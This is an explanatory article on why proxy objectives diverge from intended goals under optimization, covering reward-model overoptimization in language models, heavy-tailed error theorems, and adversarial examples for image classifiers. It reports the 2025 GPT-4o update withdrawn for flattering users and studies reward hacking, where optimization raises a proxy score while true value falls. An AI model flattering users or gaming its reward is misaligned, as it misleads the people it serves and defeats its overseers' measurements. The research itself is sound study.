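# Why proxy objectives agree with intent on typical inputs but diverge at their optima

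## Proxies, intended goals and optimization pressure

A proxy objective is a measurable score that people optimize in place of a goal that is impractical or impossible to measure directly. Funding bodies want good science and count citations. Companies want chatbots that give helpful answers and train them on ratings. People adopt such scores because they usually track the goal well on ordinary cases. But when a person or an algorithm searches hard for the highest score, the output they find often serves the goal worse than people would expect from its score, and sometimes worse than an unoptimized output.

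In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI was not testing for flattery.

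The proxy score is the number that optimization is meant to increase. True value is how well an output serves the intended goal. Error is proxy score minus true value, with both on a common scale. The base distribution is the distribution of outputs before any optimization. For a language model, it consists of the answers the model would write to a given prompt and their probabilities. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours high proxy scores.

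### Reward models

Many of the experiments on this problem use a reward model as the proxy. A reward model is a neural network that scores how much people would like a piece of text. It is trained on comparisons, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer offers a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

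Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. The network scores both answers in a pair, and a formula named after Bradley and Terry turns the difference into a predicted probability that the person chose the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, and an 88% chance if it leads by two points. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Comparing a proxy score with true value therefore requires fixing a scale first.

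True value is harder to measure. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the real aims as helpfulness and factual accuracy, which people can judge only by checking answers carefully, and it acknowledges that even their considered preferences may miss what matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then scored the optimized outputs with both. This makes true value easy to measure but, as they note, leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

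### Best-of-n and KL distance

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model doesn't change, and a larger n applies more optimization pressure.

To put a number on that pressure, researchers usually measure how far the optimized distribution π has moved from the base distribution π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

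KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The logarithm measures how much more likely optimization has made each output y, and the sum averages this over the optimized distribution. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. If someone keeps sampling until an output lands in the best tenth of the base distribution, every output in that tenth becomes ten times as likely, so the KL distance is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

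Best-of-n does something close to taking the top 1/n, though a little looser, and its KL distance is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The derivation uses each output's percentile rank u under the proxy, from 0 to 1. In the base distribution all ranks are equally likely, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies an output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL distance is the average of log n + (n−1) log u over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n−1)/n.

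The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 draws adds about four nats, so best-of-n is a poor way to apply heavy optimization pressure. Developers who want more pressure use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL distance. It is close to the real distance only when each output is so rare that n draws hardly ever repeat one. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition. A model with two equally likely outputs does not, and it can never move further than log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets. KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing different methods, though it works well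 within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same change in true value, and they point out that a model can drift in ways that change neither the proxy score nor the true one.

### What a correlation leaves out

People usually justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with the goal, and that correlation is an average over the base distribution. An output that turns up once in fifty draws gets about a fiftieth of the weight, unless its values are extreme, and one that turns up once in a million gets almost none. Optimization moves probability towards these rare outputs if they score well on the proxy.

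Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, has an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that raters reward. C has that feature in full, so it scores slightly higher than A, even though its true value is the lowest of the three outputs. Over the base distribution, the proxy still has a correlation of about 0.88 with true value, because A and B make up 98% of the draws and the proxy ranks them correctly. C reduces the covariance by only about 6%.

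Gans works the example for reinforcement learning, where the model ends up producing C almost every time as the pressure grows. Best-of-n leads to the same place. B wins only if all n draws are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and C wins unless every draw misses it, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. The mean true value of the winner is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | Chance that C wins | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
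|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.640 | 0.409 |

The last term in the formula is the value lost by selecting B. It halves with each extra draw and is close to zero by n = 5. The middle term is the value gained by selecting A instead of C, and it shrinks by only 2% per draw. The first few draws therefore make the mediocre answer, B, much less likely to be selected, while later draws mostly increase the chance of selecting C. True value peaks at n = 4 and is below its starting level by n = 19. The mean proxy score rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

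A higher correlation would not have removed the problem. If C were a hundred times rarer, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the correlation would rise to 0.999. The true value under best-of-n would then peak at almost 0.9 when n = 11, and would not fall below its starting value until n reached nearly 1,800. It would still eventually fall to 0.4. The proxy stays useful for longer when C is rarer, but a modest sample of ordinary outputs may not reveal how rare C is.

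El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how well the correlation between a proxy and its goal holds up among the top scorers alone when scores are continuous. For errors whose extreme values are comparatively common, their rule of thumb is that with an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection is much safer when errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so these thresholds are not a general law.

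### Goodhart's law

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he warned that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with that rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

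As a slogan it covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise. No inexact measure escapes this.
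- Extremal: the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An anemometer that reads low in winds beyond its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage.
- Causal: someone intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the measure. The standard story, possibly apocryphal, is of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them.

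Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so best-of-n can produce both. Gans's output C is an extremal case. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to explain most of the decline in true value that they measured, and they considered their models too weak to produce adversarial effects.

Overoptimization is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert notes that an overoptimized model gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts. Checking the proxy score on held-out data will not expose the failure, because that score measures the proxy rather than the intended goal.

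### A widening gap or an actual fall

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from failing to distinguish a proxy score that increasingly overstates true value from a decline in true value.

Suppose true value and error are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. An output with a proxy score of 2 then has, on average, a true value of 1 and an error of 1. At a score of 6, each averages 3, so the gap between score and true value has tripled, but so has true value. It therefore still makes sense to pick the top scorer, as long as its score isn't taken as its true value. In Gans's example that policy does very badly, and it is best to stop at four draws. The turning point is where true value peaks. Overoptimization is the range beyond it, where the proxy score still rises while true value falls.

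Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish three outcomes. In the "benign" case, the correlation among top scorers falls to zero, but true value still rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case, true value stays below its maximum, however high the score goes. In the "strong" case, it falls to its minimum, as it does with output C. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier made a simpler distinction between further optimization that is useless and further optimization that does harm. Both sets of definitions describe what happens as optimization pressure grows without limit, but a developer choosing between n = 4 and n = 400 needs to know where the turning point lies and whether any sign of it appears beforehand.

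There are three proposed explanations for the divergence. The first is that selecting for a high score also selects for error, so the outcome depends on how error is distributed. The second is that a proxy is accurate only near the data it was fitted to, and optimization leaves that region. The third is that the proxy omits things people care about, and the optimizer trades them away for a higher score. All three can be true of the same system, but they lead to different predictions about when true value should fall. Four disputes depend on those predictions: whether every imperfect proxy must fail under strong enough optimization, whether true value in practice falls or only stops rising, whether anyone can predict the turning point before passing it, and whether keeping a system close to its typical behaviour prevents the failure.

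## First view: selection for a high score also selects error

The statistical explanation needs little more than the definition of error. Each output's proxy score U is the sum of its true value V and its error X:

U = V + X

Top scorers tend to have large errors, even if the errors are random. Whether they also have high true values depends on how the true value V and the error X are distributed.

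### Gaussian error

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero. An output with score u and true value v must have an error of u − v. Among outputs with score u, the density of v is therefore proportional to

exp( −v² / 2Var(V) ) × exp( −(u − v)² / 2Var(X) )

The exponent is quadratic in v, so true value follows a normal distribution among these outputs too, and its mean is the v that makes the expression largest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v / Var(V) = (u − v) / Var(X), and solving for v gives

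E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Expected true value keeps rising in proportion to the score. The rest of the score is expected error, which also grows in proportion, so high-scoring options tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is then 0.8, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.89. The top scorer among 10 draws averages 1.72, of which 1.38 is true value and 0.34 is error. The top scorer among 1,000 averages 3.62, of which 2.90 is true value and 0.72 is error. Both parts have roughly doubled, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

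### Why the tail of the error matters

This favorable result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, compare two explanations of the same high score. The output may be good with a modest error, or poor with a larger one. The first explanation requires less error, and the result depends on how much more probable that makes it.

Suppose half of all outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). If p is the density of the error, the odds that an output with score s is good are p(s − 1) to p(s). The table gives the resulting probabilities for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1:

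| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian error, the density falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of error, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good output. With Laplace error, the density falls by the same factor with every unit, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. With Student's t error, the density falls only as a power of the error. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of which kind of output produced it.

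A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with Student's t, the lognormal and power laws. Gaussian, Laplace and bounded distributions are light-tailed. Gui and colleagues proved that the pattern in the table holds whenever true value is bounded and independent of error. As the score rises, expected true value approaches its maximum with Gaussian error, levels off below the maximum with Laplace error, and returns to its average without selection with heavy-tailed error.

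Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved two theorems for true values that may be unbounded. They model optimization as keeping every output that scores above a threshold t, and track the mean true value of those outputs as t rises. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

In the first case, error is light-tailed and V has no upper limit, so mean true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Light-tailed here means that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which is true of a normal error but not an exponential one. For any level c, however high, an output with true value below c needs at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold than an output with true value above c + 1. At high thresholds, that extra unit is so improbable that outputs below c almost disappear from the selection.

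In the second theorem, error is heavy-tailed and mean true value returns to its base average. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent draws have a huge sum, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. Its tail must also be heavier than that of true value by more than a factor of t. The proof compares the ways an output could pass a high threshold. A moderately large true value plus a moderately large error is improbable, because huge sums rarely come from two moderate terms. A huge true value is much rarer than a huge error. Most outputs that pass therefore have ordinary true values and huge errors. Because the tail of the error is so flat, an output with a true value of 2 is hardly more likely to pass than one with a true value of 0, so the outputs that pass have about the same mix of true values as the base distribution.

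Independent error can wipe out all the gains from selection, which the technical post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* calls catastrophic, but it can't make the average true value lower than that of a random draw. The post gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at x, an output needs a true value of at least t − x to pass the threshold t, and cutting off the low end of a distribution can't lower its mean. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average.

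El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish useless from harmful optimization by the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation goes to about zero and strong when it becomes negative. Exponential error gives the weak form. For example, if true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, their formula shows that mean true value levels off at 0.90, however strict the selection. This happens even though the correlation over the base distribution is 0.94.

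Power-law error gives the strong form because, when such an error exceeds some level, the expected overshoot is proportional to that level. A poor output needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to pass by more. The worst of the outputs that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores. As selection tightens, true value first rises and then falls back to its average before selection. This counts only as "weak" under the stricter definitions that Majka and El-Mhamdi later adopted, because true value does not end at its minimum.

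The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the tail of true value. If true value has the heavier power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and true value among top scorers goes to 1, so the proxy is excellent at the extremes. If both have power-law tails but the error's is heavier, harm can begin only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 that of true value, harm began only when selection kept about one output in four million. With a bounded true value and the same ratio, it began at around one in 256.

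Simulations show how much this might affect a real search. Kwa and colleagues drew true values with twice the standard deviation of the errors and applied best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the selected option kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, selection never raised true value.

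Gui and colleagues found that true value fell within 512 draws for Student's t errors with up to six degrees of freedom, at all six correlations they tried. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it milder. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at 512 draws. Both error distributions are heavy-tailed, and the theory predicts that true value eventually returns to the base average in both cases.

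### A defect in one output in 1,000

The limits in these theorems can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose true value is standard normal and the proxy score equals true value, except that one in 1,000 outputs, chosen at random, scores 10 points too high. The correlation between score and true value is 0.95.

| Minimum score | Mean true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
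| 4 | 0.13 |

Only about one output in 32,000 scores above 4 without inflation, so nearly every output that passes the highest threshold is an ordinary one with an inflated score.

This error is never larger than 10, so it is light-tailed. It is also independent of true value, so the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies, and true value must eventually grow without limit. Once the threshold passes 10, even outputs with inflated scores have to be good to qualify. But the theorem doesn't rule out a drop in true value at the point where a developer stops. Under best-of-n, mean true value peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140, drops to about 0.9 near n = 2,600, and is back up to 2.5 by n = 100,000.

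Therefore, only the part of the tail that the search can reach matters. Kwa and colleagues concede that a language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

Gui and colleagues found a condition that applies to all scores, not only in the limit of very high ones. If the density of the error is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, expected true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true value. If the density is not log-concave, expected true value falls over some range of scores for some distribution of true value. Normal and Laplace densities are log-concave, but heavy-tailed densities and those with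 a small separate lump of errors around 10 are not.

They also proved that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ, so small tests can miss it. In the example above, a sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no inflated score.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat, a test much closer to how people use reward models.

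The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with a slight right skew and an outlier. Because sampling is an inefficient way to explore the far tail, the study also used an algorithm that edits tokens to raise the score. Its best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama's log-probability of writing that result was about −1,340, so ordinary sampling would effectively never produce it.

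They concluded that the evidence is consistent with light-tailed error, and it supports no stronger conclusion. They measured the tail of the score, not of the error. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, but it doesn't show whether error depends on true value. A sample of 16,000 outputs also can't rule out rarer defects. A defect that affects one output in 100,000 has an 85% chance of being absent from such a sample. Best-of-n with n = 16,000 would usually miss it too, but reinforcement learning can keep making the defect more likely once training has found it.

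Later measurements support this. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small language model to score highly with a Skywork reward model, which was given only the raw tokens of each response, not the prompt. Under the usual KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew well beyond that of a normal distribution, while a second reward model's scores for the same responses rose and then fell. This shows that responses rarely produced by ordinary sampling can get extreme scores, though not that the theorems predict failure here, since they concern the base distribution.

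A pooled sample may also hide differences between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded scale, so their result does not measure how often extreme errors occur.

The most direct evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt, to see whether the top eighth of responses by score were correct more often than average. In 59 of the 65 combinations, they were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. When Eurus-RM-7B was used to pick the best of n responses, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n =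 32. With three other models, selection reduced accuracy from n = 2 onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. One of the three was a Starling 7B model, from the family whose scores had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. The spread of the top scores, calculated without using correctness, was no better than chance at predicting where a smaller n would help.

### When error depends on true value

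The theorems' favourable results all assume that error and true value are independent, which critics of this approach find implausible. A reward model's errors come from features of the text that often affect the text's quality too. Kwa and colleagues accept this point. They think dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimization, which should not have happened if the error were light-tailed and independent. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

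Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi let true value and error be jointly Gaussian with covariance c. If a is the variance of true value and b the variance of error, the slope becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

True value still grows in proportion to the score whenever a + c is positive, that is, whenever the proxy correlates positively with the goal. A negative covariance can even steepen the slope, because good outputs then tend to get scores that are too low, so one that scores highly anyway must be very good.

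But a joint Gaussian distribution keeps the spread of the errors the same at every level of true value. Gui and colleagues show that if each output's error is Gaussian but its spread depends on true value, extreme selection converges on whichever true value has the widest spread. This happens because, far enough into the tail, a wider bell curve always overtakes a narrower one, even if the narrower one has a higher centre. If poor outputs have the widest spread, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw, as it did in their simulations within 512 draws.

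*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) turns the same idea into a rough turning point. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, while those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The best score among n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two best scores equal gives

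n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)² )

Accuracy first rises with n and later falls, and n* marks roughly where the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one. The value of n* is very sensitive to the spreads. With a gap of 1 between the means and σ₁ = 1, n* is about 7 if σ₂ is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 268,000 if it is 1.2. Predicting the turning point this way would therefore require very precise measurements of the spreads.

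Making a proxy more accurate can make the results of selection worse. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4. If the two are independent, mean true value grows without limit as selection pushes the score up, at a fifth of the score's rate. Removing the error from every output whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1 makes the proxy perfect for the best outputs and leaves it unbiased at every level of true value. But mean true value among the top scorers then goes to zero, because only mediocre outputs can get the large positive errors that very high scores require. Before the change, excellent outputs could get them too.

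When the error has heavy tails, tighter selection can make mean true value fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail for worse outputs. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low true values, and true value falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens when error and true value are independent. A developer therefore can't predict how bad the outcome will be from the thickness of the tail alone.

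*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from theorems like these that the strong form is plausibly the default, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. The paper is probably right about the conditions, since it would be remarkably lucky for an error to be both log-concave and independent of true value. But failing those conditions only makes a fall in true value possible, and the fall may require more selection than the search applies. If true value does fall, independent errors can at worst undo the gains from selection. The outcome can be worse than a random draw only if large errors occur disproportionately in poor outputs. Gui and colleagues found the top eighth of responses less accurate than average in only six of 65 combinations, though they had no more than 32 responses to each prompt. Which outputs get the large errors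 depends on how people built the proxy and what data they used, which the equation U = V + X leaves out.

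## Second view: the proxy is accurate only near the data it was fitted to

People build many proxies by collecting examples with known values, choosing a flexible family of functions, and running an algorithm that adjusts the function until its outputs match those values. This constrains the function near the examples. Elsewhere, its outputs depend on the choice of family and the details of training, and nobody has checked them. According to the extrapolation view, a search for high scores tends to end in these unchecked regions, where the scores are unreliable.

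A straight-line fit shows how this can happen without any random error. Suppose true value depends on a quantity x as x − x²/4, and the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The best-fitting straight line is about 0.75x + 0.04.

| x | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0.00 |

Within the range of the data, the line is never off by more than 0.042, and its correlation with true value is 0.996. True value peaks at x = 2 and returns to zero at x = 4, but the line keeps rising. A parabola would have fitted better and located the peak. However, with only twenty measurements, each with noise of about 0.05, the curvature would usually be too small to detect.

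The size of the errors on ordinary inputs doesn't predict the failure here. Best-of-n would be safe for any n, because it can only pick an x between 0 and 1, where a larger x is better. The harm comes from an optimizer that can push x above 1. In this extremal form of Goodhart's law, the outcome depends on which inputs the optimizer can reach, as well as on how often large errors occur in the base distribution.

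### Adversarial examples

The largest body of evidence comes from image classifiers, which are neural networks that give each possible label a score, usually a probability, that researchers call the network's confidence. The score for "lion" is a proxy for whether the picture shows a lion, and anyone with access to the network can search for pictures that raise it. Such a search can produce an adversarial example, which is an ordinary picture changed slightly so that the network mislabels it, although people still see the same object.

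Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave these examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that made the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. One of their networks mislabelled 1.54% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel cut its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. Random noise more than four times as large caused an error rate of only 4.3%. For AlexNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, the average change needed was 0.0065.

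Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper search. Training a network already involves computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss J (a measure of how wrong the output is) changes with each of the network's parameters. The same calculation can give the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Their method shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

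x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. A single step is often enough because small changes to many pixels add up. If the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the step changes the score by εmn, since every pixel pushes it in the same direction. If the signs were random, most of the pushes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change would be εm√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen step moves the score about 388 times as far as a random step of the same size.

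Designers make neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances because that makes them easier to train. One type of network normally mislabels about 1% of MNIST digits. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the method raised that to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, though people can easily read such digits. Combining twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds didn't help much, as an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

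Goodfellow and colleagues increased the perturbation size ε and found that the wrong labels persist over wide ranges of ε, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had supposed that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. The direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, so an optimizer needs little precision to find an error.

### Pictures of nothing

Adversarial examples start from real pictures, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for any image that would get a high score. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps the highest scorers. Within 50 generations, it produced static-like images that an MNIST network labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

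AlexNet was harder to fool with images evolved one pixel at a time. After 20,000 generations, median confidence across its 1,000 categories was only 21.6%, though 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median reached 88.1% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. People could not recognize the objects, but the images had some of their features. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Many images repeated one such feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence.

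Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only to tell its categories apart. Training divides the space of possible images among the labels, and the region labelled "lion" can be far larger than the part of it that contains pictures of lions. An image deep inside that region can score very highly while resembling nothing in the training data. In the straight-line example, too, the highest scores lie furthest from the data.

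Goodfellow and colleagues found that this could happen without any search. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and it gave 98.35% of them some digit label with more than 50% confidence. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to particular points, gave none of the noise images a confident label. It still mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. This is good evidence for the extrapolation view, because a score that falls with distance from the data removes most of the false confidence. But such networks generalize poorly to new pictures of the same things, and the researchers had little success training deeper versions.

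Adding the failures to the training data had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images into an extra category, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. With MNIST, new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of this. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also assigned the extra category to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style, which would give little protection against a different search.

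### Robustness in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. In Goodfellow and colleagues' first version, this reduced the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Many later defences turned out to make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors.

Researchers now compare models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the main ranking for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and 30 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements for seventeen ImageNet models under attacks that change each colour value by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of its range.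 A 2024 model near the middle of the group labelled 79.1% of unaltered images correctly but only 53.1% under attack. Thirteen years after the discovery, a typical model built to resist these changes still loses about a third of its correct answers to a change that people would hardly notice.

### Why rare errors can be so close

A network can classify nearly every randomly altered picture correctly and still have an error very close to almost every one of them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

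Take a correctly labelled image and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the network mislabels, and suppose that a flat boundary at distance d separates the correct region from the errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so it exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to μ gives

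d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula for this distance does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the noise moves the image by about σ√n, which is 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The network is right on 99% of random changes of about that length, yet a change of length 0.23, about 170 times shorter, can make it wrong.

Lowering the error rate helps remarkably little:

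| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

In many dimensions, a region of errors can contain a tiny share of the noisy images and still come very close to the original image. The error rate measures only the size of that region, so it can be low even when a search would find an error a short distance away.

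The formula is exact only when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For errors of any other shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which guarantees that if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A half-space is therefore the best case. But this bound applies to the noisy copies and doesn't guarantee an error this close to the original image.

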